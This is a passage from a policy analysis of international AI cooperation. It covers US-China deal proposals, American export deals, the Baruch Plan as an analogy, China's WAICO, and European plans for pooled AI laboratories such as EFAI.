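*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. In the story, a majority of nations decides, weighted by their bargaining power. The critic suspects that any more definite rule that suited either the United States or China would be unacceptable to the other. If they were the only members, nobody could break a tie, and giving other countries votes would hand them the decision. MAGIC and OpenSeek have the same gap, so choosing limits over joint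 building doesn't remove the need to agree on who decides.

In reply to the critique, Kokotajlo argued that even a loose agreement would be much better than none, and that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want one. If China catches up, he said, it will need a deal less but the United States will need one more. This is true, but both governments must want a deal at the same time, and on his account a change in the gap between them makes one keener and the other more reluctant.

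Supporters have a better reply, which is that the gains from cooperating would be large. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that terms both sides would agree to would be hard to find at best, since some commentators expect China to reject permanent second place and the United States to insist on first. But he notes that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure became great enough, and that large gains from trade often lead to a deal. Astral Codex Ten similarly expects AI to create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. But extra wealth would do little to persuade a government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival, unless that government also feared losing control of its own AI.

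According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, being adopted at only 5 to 20 percent. Friedman cites its estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He would start with narrower steps that a government could reverse, such as limited inspections, crisis hotlines and common tests for particular catastrophic capabilities. The US and China have so far agreed to something closer to his list than to any of the grand plans. In September 2026, they settled on talks and a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

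## The case for a leader keeping its advantage

The US government has agreed to talk to China about AI, but its stated policy is to stay ahead of every other country. The White House set out this policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose official summary describes a "race to achieve global dominance". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the announcement of the plan (White House, 2025). President Trump was blunter, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

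Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted the US to be ahead in AI. But according to Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Biden's officials treated AI as a race that a country could lead but never finish, while Trump's officials think someone will win. A government that expects a winner will place great value on its chance of winning alone.

Some advocates want the state to direct the AI race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects states that have superintelligence to hold "complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI, which would keep the lead among allies. Katzke and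 Futerman (2024) quote all three in *The Manhattan Trap* as examples of the view they oppose.

Others want a national effort without a state laboratory. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argues that a second Manhattan Project is not feasible because the best researchers work for a few private companies. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The government would set goals, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies, and the companies would build the AI.

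### The arguments against sharing

A leader that shares ownership of the project also shares control of it. Under the two-thirds rule for founders in Forethought's alliance plan, any four allies could stop the release of a model. If each held the average allied share, those four would together own 7.5 percent of the project, compared with 52 percent for the United States.

The more confident the leader is, the less reason it has to join. If a government thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning alone and that the winner takes everything, going alone is worth 80 percent of the prize, while the plan offers 52 percent. To make up the difference, the joint project would have to produce a prize more than 1.5 times as large, or a much safer one. If the government put its chance at 50 percent, it would do slightly better by joining.

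Members of a joint project also slow its decisions, which matters when a lead is short. Intelsat's members could delay some important decisions for sixty days. If a joint AI project stopped work for that long whenever its members disagreed, two disagreements would use up more than half of a seven-month lead. In the Action Plan, the White House complains mostly about what international bodies decide, saying that bodies such as the United Nations and the G7 have promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct.

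A national project would also need ways to slow or pause development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any project run by the US government have a board with the power to block the training of new models, and rules for emergency pauses. The US might therefore still have to slow down if it went alone, but only Americans would make that decision.

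A shared project also raises the risk of theft, because each member adds officials, researchers and perhaps buildings through which a rival could reach the model weights. But a leader that works alone is also at risk. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Laye thinks Silicon Valley lacks experience in counterespionage, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. As long as private companies guard the weights on their own, keeping foreign partners out leaves much of the risk in place.

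Finally, a legislature is unlikely to fund something that other countries can veto. The American share of Forethought's $1 trillion training run would be $520 billion, and members of Congress would have to explain to voters why four allies could stop the country from using what it had bought. A treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the Senate, while a president might be able to start a national project with less support. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act could let the government direct companies and computing power into such a project, though she notes that people dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

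This argument is stronger against giving partners votes than against having partners at all. Belfield's version of an alliance project avoids most of the objection by leaving the final decision to the US government.

### Selling access without sharing ownership

The leader can get much of what it wants from other countries by selling them AI. In the Action Plan, the White House offers American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", so the alliance's members are customers. The stated aim of the executive order behind the export programme, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI.

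Under the programme, groups of companies put together packages that cover every layer, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. They submitted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to the news agency IANS (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in November 2026 (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", now the department's term for AI in general.) American diplomats offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

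The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal in which the leader sells access on its own terms. The department will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies will run in Qatar and up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The deal includes security rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity, and the department will monitor compliance.

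Qatar may receive a lot of hardware even though it has no say in how American companies develop AI. QAI's allocation alone is larger than the 79,000 chips that Abecassis and colleagues estimate the six other G7 members had in total in October 2025, although the two figures may not count the same kind of chip.

Exporting AI is a cheap substitute for pooling for the leader. The United States would pay more than half the costs of a joint project, whereas customers pay for exports, and American companies earn tens of billions of dollars from Qatar alone. Exports also secure some allegiance, since a country that has built its data centres and software around American products will find it expensive to switch. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Werbach quotes, describes the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models" on American hardware all over the world. Tokens are the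 small pieces of text that a model processes, so Krishnan is measuring success by how much American AI is used.

The seller also keeps the power to change the terms. A chip export rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the government filed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. This prevents Chinese companies from getting around the ban on shipping such chips to China by renting access to them abroad.

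The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips could end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so they can keep building data centres in those countries while local firms wait for licences. In a joint project, members would expect a say in a change like this.

But Washington has had to consider its customers' reactions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The think tank CNAS (2025) noted that the rule caused a backlash among allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights.

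Exports have other limits as a substitute. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway, since these would add no influence. An Atlantic Council commentary called the Action Plan's approach to partners "all sticks, few carrots". The White House recommends using tariffs and export rules that reach goods made abroad against close allies that supply adversaries with technology the United States withholds. The United States needs such threats because allies control parts of the chip supply chain, and selling them AI does not change that.

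Selling AI also doesn't stop anyone else from building it, because customers, unlike members of Forethought's alliance, don't promise to give up frontier training. Exports serve the leader better than pooling if it mainly wants income and influence, but they don't help if it wants to end the race so that it can slow down safely.

### The Manhattan Trap

In their reply, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race, but argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Together, these are the reasons to fear that a rival will build superintelligence first, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make three disasters more likely.

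One danger is war, which Goldstein and Salib also fear. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. China might therefore attack American data centres or chip factories early, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping to keep the war small.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

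- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
- The United States might hide its project, but the energy use, construction and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might believe it could still win, but only in a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

Spying doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the research, it keeps up and the American lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

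Another danger is loss of control. To overpower every military and every competing AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, probably by automating AI research. Its makers would have little time to develop ways of controlling it, and if they lost control of it, they would face something stronger than their own armed forces. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they argue that a decisive military advantage would make it more likely and more harmful.

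The remaining danger is that a race to defend democracy could end up destroying it in the United States. If the United States won and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

### Whether holding back is rational

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example payoffs, read in the order that fits their explanation, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

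If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a state's average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a leader thinks racing alone is worth 9, it must be more than 50 percent sure that its rival is holding back before it will hold back too. If it thinks racing alone is worth more than 10, it will race whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to set the value low, but someone who expects to win safely will set it higher.

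Their argument works well against Aschenbrenner's position. He can't treat superintelligence as decisive and also assume that China will let the United States finish building it. Amodei's coalition has the same problem, because China has little reason to be less afraid of a group of democracies with military superiority than of a single democracy with it.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works less well against much of what the US government is doing. They acknowledge that American politicians mostly wanted a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. The export programme fits that aim. If AI strengthens a country gradually, through sales and wide use, rivals have time to respond and no single project is worth a war. Trump's talk of a winner is much closer to the assumptions that Katzke and Futerman attack.

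Leaders may also doubt that any AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the first state to build it would gain no decisive advantage, and states would lose their best reasons to race and to attack. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

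Even if a leader accepts all the assumptions, the argument supports only mutual restraint, not a joint project. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections, and don't argue for a joint project. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is close to building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. The example leaves out the risks of war and a coup, which would strengthen the case for stopping. The 20 percent may also be too high, since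 Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But with the example's numbers, the United States would prefer to stop only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent. If a president thought the risk of losing control was only 2 percent, the agreement would have to reduce that chance to below 2 percent, which would require much better inspections.

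## The case for a lagging great power refusing a junior seat

A lagging great power might refuse a junior seat even though it would seem to gain the most from sharing, since a minority share in the world's best AI might be worth more than full ownership of a weaker one. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer in 1946, when the United States had the atomic bomb and it did not, and tested its own bomb three years later.

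### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began with a March 1946 report by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led a panel of consultants. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Rather than set punishments, they proposed that the Authority spread its plants over several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

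President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added punishments. In his version, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules.

The plan would have taken effect in stages:

1. States would agree on a treaty and set up the Authority, which would survey uranium deposits everywhere, including in the Soviet Union.
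2. The Authority would take over mines and plants, and its inspectors would look for secret ones.
3. Once controls and punishments were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge of how to make them.

Baruch gave no dates for the United States to give up its bombs, so it could have kept them for years after the Soviet Union had opened its territory to inspectors.

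Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. They would have six months to pass laws against violations. Committees would discuss how to share scientific information and enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the only state with bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections of declared sites, but it still rejected international ownership.

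The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The vote also illustrated one Soviet objection. Most members of the Authority would have been friendly to the United States, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from punishing it. Those members would also have had a say over the Soviet nuclear power industry. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium and some of its secret factories were, and the United States, which had atomic bombs and long-range bombers, could have used this information to choose targets.

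The United States would also have kept the engineers who built its bombs, so it could have started again quickly after destroying them. The Soviet Union would have stopped before it learned how to build a bomb. The Americans had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, but they exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

Historians disagree about whether either side wanted a deal. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans had done. Acheson blamed Baruch, and wrote in his memoirs that the language about punishment was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required.

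The two leaders' actions fit Bernstein's view. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. This early start makes it doubtful that milder language would have been enough, although a government can start a programme partly to trade it away.

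### How a junior seat becomes permanent

The Soviet Union would have had no way to enforce the bargain once it had stopped its own programme. The same problem could arise between the two bakers. Suppose Ben, who earns 30,000 euros a year alone, accepts 35,000 a year in the merged shop. He sells his oven, and his customers get used to going to Anna's. A year later, Anna offers him only 12,000. He accepts because starting again would now bring him 10,000. Over two years he earns 47,000, compared with 60,000 if he had never joined. If Ben sees this coming, he turns down the 35,000, even though it is more than he earns alone.

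A lagging great power offered a junior seat faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could later gain by breaking it. A business partner can sue over a broken contract, but no court can make a great power keep its word. A state's share in a joint project is therefore worth roughly what the state could still get by walking out, whatever the treaty promises.

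A state that stops frontier AI work quickly loses the ability to do it. Its researchers leave, its chips become outdated within a few years, and its chipmakers lose the customers whose orders fund better chips. Meanwhile, the leader's companies would keep training models for the project, probably with much of the computing power on the leader's soil. If the project collapsed, the leader could carry on almost at once, while the laggard would have to rebuild.

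Votes would give China little protection under the alliance plan that Forethought modelled on Intelsat. Even if China bought all the equity that the plan reserves for later buyers, it would hold less than 24 percent, too little to block a decision that needs two thirds of the vote. The founders have a second vote on major decisions, but China would have no part in it because it would not be a founder.

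A lagging great power that builds its own AI, even a weaker one, avoids depending on a foreign supplier. The weaker AI may also be enough to protect it, just as a small nuclear arsenal can deter a country with a much larger one. But this comparison holds only if an AI that is somewhat behind can still protect a country from a rival with a better one.

### China's preference for its own AI

China already accepts worse technology in return for independence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that the country must master high-end chips and basic software and build AI systems under its own control. That September, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Huawei and other domestic makers could not fully replace American chips, so the policy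 left China with less computing power. It also protected Chinese chipmakers from competition, so independence may not have been the only motive. Even so, a government wary of American chips in its own data centres has more reason to be wary of an American-led organisation that also holds the models.

Chinese companies have also made foreigners less dependent on American AI by releasing model weights. In November 2025 Werbach described DeepSeek as fully committed to open release and said that Alibaba and Baidu were moving the same way, no doubt with the state's encouragement. This reduces what a joint project led by the United States can offer. Countries that could buy access to the project's models might settle for a free Chinese model a few months behind.

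How much China loses by being second depends on what its leaders think AI is for. Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages in the field of artificial intelligence", which Werbach contrasts with American talk of winning. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In Lu's account, the United States concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while China builds computing networks and spreads AI through factories and public services. Lu admits that the Chinese approach has rising coordination costs and that nobody can predict when it will produce breakthroughs. But if most of the benefit comes from using AI widely, a country can do well with models some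 months old, and a share in the most advanced one is worth less.

Lu is an academic, and Chinese military thinkers give more weight to being behind. In the same collection, Qi Haotian writes that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI. Qi warns that better AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use them or lose them. A state with that fear would be unlikely to leave its most advanced AI in an organisation that its rival controls.

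These scholars recommend much more modest forms of cooperation than a joint laboratory. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, suggests joint discussions on testing, channels for reporting incidents and more meetings between experts. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao would add pilot projects in areas such as disaster management, farming and forecasting epidemics. Neither proposes that the two countries build frontier models together. Sun also says cooperation should not turn into a "G2", meaning joint leadership by the two powers. That objection would apply to OpenSeek, the proposed US-Chinese laboratory, even though China would be an equal partner in it.

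### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an international AI organisation in which it is the senior member. Premier Li Qiang proposed the body in Shanghai in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement…*, 2026).

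Eight more soon joined. SESEC, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, lists the 37 members by region:

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Iran |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
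| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

The list includes no member of the G7 or the European Union, and neither India nor South Korea. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. But three members (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) are among the five countries for which the United States added chip licence requirements in November 2026.

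WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's main task is to help members use AI, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI products with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications agencies, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

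WAICO is not a shared AI project of the kind that Forethought or the MAGIC proposal describes, because its announced work does not include jointly building frontier models or banning anyone else from building them. The Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻 report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) said that membership would not unnecessarily limit a country's own AI development or affect its cooperation with others. A lagging state could easily accept those terms, which also let China keep its whole programme while other members adopt its models and perhaps its standards. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will have a real choice of standards or end up with Chinese ones.

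WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. China became the first country to ratify its founding agreement when the standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Three days later, China's foreign ministry said the organisation had 38 founding members and that it would work to get it running (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement, in a decision published on 18 November, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, 2026).

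Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to unequal representation. The state newspaper 经济日报, in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), complained that developing countries have far too little say in how the world governs AI. China has a similar complaint about the International Monetary Fund, where its share of the votes is well below its share of the world economy. That experience would probably influence how it viewed a minority share in an AI project.

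### The case for joining early

A laggard that expects to fall further behind has a reason to take a junior seat now. While China is only months behind, it can offer to stop racing, and the leader has reason to make concessions in return. China can also offer good researchers, and it refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic products need. If the American lead in computing power turns into a much larger lead in AI, a Chinese promise not to race will be worth little, and China may be offered worse terms or no seat.

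European governments benefited from joining Intelsat early, since they obtained much better terms nine years later. But they didn't have to give up their own space programmes, and they weren't military rivals of the United States. Relying on the United States also limited what they could do. When France and Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite in the 1970s, Washington agreed only if they did not use the satellite commercially. This strengthened the case for Ariane, Europe's own rocket.

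The Soviet case shows how badly a government can misjudge how far behind a rival is. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviets built one four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies. If Stalin had believed Groves and accepted a permanent junior position, he would have given up a programme that was about to succeed.

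A lagging power may find it harder to protect itself with AI than with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union needed only the ability to destroy American cities, and extra American bombs did not take that ability away. With AI that keeps improving itself, there might be no level of capability that keeps a lagging country safe, so it could keep working and still become easier to defeat each year. If Chinese leaders came to expect this, they would see their own weaker AI as poor protection. A junior seat would then become more attractive, but so would an attack on American data centres before the gap grew too wide.

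## The case for middle powers pooling without the leaders

A mid-sized economy that refuses a junior role in a shared project has much less to fall back on than China, because it has no frontier programme of its own. Some writers therefore want these countries to stop waiting for an offer from Washington or Beijing and build advanced AI together. This would avoid the hardest negotiations, since no member would have to give up a lead or promise to stop work outside the project. But the members may not have enough resources between them to build AI worth having.

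### Four ways to get frontier AI

The fullest argument for such a pool is the blueprint that Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. They argue that middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", can escape the choice between dependency and weakness only by pooling. To show this, they compare four strategies:

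| Strategy | Closeness to the frontier | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Poor | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind, and perhaps further in future | Partial | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial, and may need foreign owners | High, because each country duplicates the others |
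| Join a multinational partnership | Competitive | Strong | Shared |

The paper adapts its table from another group's paper and adds the partnership. Countries already use the other strategies, so the table lists those strategies' known faults. The partnership does not exist yet, so the table describes it as its supporters hope it would work.

The pool's most serious competitors are open models, which cost almost nothing. In their table, Abecassis and colleagues put open models more than six months behind the frontier, but elsewhere they say that some trail by only three months in certain capabilities. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. A pool that ended up six months behind would therefore give its members a worse model than they could download for free.

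Abecassis and colleagues have several replies. Licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military applications. A country that always uses slightly worse models loses some efficiency across its whole economy. Most importantly, governments may stop companies from releasing the weights once models become dangerous enough, as they restricted nuclear technology and cryptography.

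On that last argument, the pool is insurance against losing the supply of free models. Members would have to start paying while those models were still good, because a laboratory takes years to build. But countries could keep using the models they had already downloaded, so a ban on new releases would make them fall behind only gradually.

### Compute, talent and data

The members would pool three things. The first is compute, since ten countries can share one training run instead of each paying for its own. Abecassis and colleagues propose using a few core sites and linking data centres across borders for some of the training, though they accept that a single large site performs slightly better.

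Much of the European compute they were counting on is late. They expected Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer, in 2026, but *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gives 2027. They also expected five gigafactories, which are very large data centres, by 2027. The EU now hopes to have up to seven, but Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as their opening date.

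The main evidence on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This count measures how many have a connection to a middle power, not how many would move, and it includes a French researcher who has spent ten years in California. Abecassis and colleagues think that high salaries, large computers and a project with public aims could bring many of them home. They cite Meta as a warning because it had plenty of chips and data but seemed to struggle because it had too few leading researchers.

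Data is the weakest of the three advantages. Most training data is already public, which helps everyone equally. The main expense is paying experts to label and correct examples, which members could split. They could also contribute public records and industrial data, but companies would need a reason to share data that helps them compete.

### What it costs to reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the most expensive training run and the hardware for the largest computing cluster, in billions of dollars:

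| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The cost projection starts from estimates for two models by Elon Musk's company xAI, $480 million to train Grok 4 and $3 billion for the hardware cluster behind Grok 3. It assumes that costs keep growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times for clusters. The training figures cover a single run and include hardware and electricity but not staff. A company at the frontier also pays for experiments, failed attempts and the next model.

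If these projections are right, middle powers can afford to compete. If ten countries split the costs equally, each would pay $660 million for the 2028 training run and about $2 billion for the cluster.

But other forecasts are much higher. In 2024 Amodei expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the figure in the table. Aschenbrenner forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. The projection falls within Belfield's range of $10 billion to $100 billion for clusters in that year, but the top of the range is five times the projection. The forecasts differ even more for 2030. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the leading training run would cost about $38 billion that year, while Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

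Developers seldom publish what they spend on a training run, so the 2026 figure is hard to check. The cluster figures are easier to check, and they look too low. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimated that about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would cost €400 million, including the connections between them. It also reported that OpenAI was building clusters with more than 100,000 of these chips. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost €8 billion, well above the $5.7 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster in 2026.

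### A CERN for AI under EU law

CFG's own plan, *Building CERN for AI*, calls for a budget closer to these sums, at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion of that for data centres. The institution would work on trustworthy AI. Its models would not have to match the best from the start, but its design should allow them to do so eventually.

The founders would be EU countries, their close partners in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more than partial members, vote, and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would join only in less sensitive research and products. CFG models these tiers on CERN, which has full members, associates and observers. Changing strategy or admitting new members could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders, so that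 newcomers could not outvote the founders.

Staff at a central site would do the sensitive research, and the institution would fund teams at universities and companies across the member countries to do the rest. This would keep the most dangerous knowledge in one place while still letting many governments show voters some work at home, which matters to states that expect a fair return on their contributions. National representatives would sit on the board and set the overall strategy, managers would run the institution day to day, and companies could advise but not vote.

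CFG recommends that the project take the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, a body the EU can set up for joint research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, admit countries outside the EU, sell products and set its own salaries. It is also quick to create. EuroHPC, also a Joint Undertaking, began work ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation like CERN would take years.

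EuroHPC is a less encouraging example for staffing. In 2023 it recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36, and blamed a small administration and a shortage of specialists. CFG replies that EuroHPC chose its own restrictive hiring rules and that a new body could avoid them. That is legally possible, but the governments on the board would have to accept salaries far above those of their own officials.

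### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland), working with the European Commission, launched a much smaller joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will be non-profit and based on open science, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

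EFAI will begin with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years. One partner is Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. Another is AMD, an American chip designer, which is a founding partner even though the project is meant to promote European independence. The private money comes to €160 million a year, and paying a hundred leading researchers a million euros each per year would use more than 60 percent of it.

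The founding countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. This equals about 11,400 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, running day and night. The Élysée describes the contribution as planned, not committed.

This is a lot for a research laboratory, but very little for a developer of frontier models:

- It is just under half of what JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, could supply in a year.
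- It is about a ninth of one of the clusters that OpenAI was building in early 2025, and OpenAI's chips were probably faster.
- Qatar's national AI company may receive almost nine times as many chips under its deal with the United States.

EFAI's computing power can also be compared with the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, which is 10^27 operations for a training run without permission. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses around 40 percent of that. At this rate, EFAI's chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a year, so they would not reach the limit even if they spent all five years training one model. With chips two or three times as fast, they would reach it in about three years.

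EFAI's founders want to look beyond large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, rather than compete with those systems. They describe research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. This focus makes the small budget more reasonable. It may also make the project easier for France to support, since EFAI would not be a publicly funded competitor to Mistral, the French company that builds large language models.

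EFAI has about a thirtieth of the money that CFG's plan called for, and none of the non-EU founders. It will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets a group of EU countries run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval. The governments have agreed to share research, but they have not pooled enough resources to build a frontier model.

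European companies are making joint plans of their own. A day after EFAI's launch, the French and Dutch leaders announced that eight large firms had pledged to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

### The gigafactories

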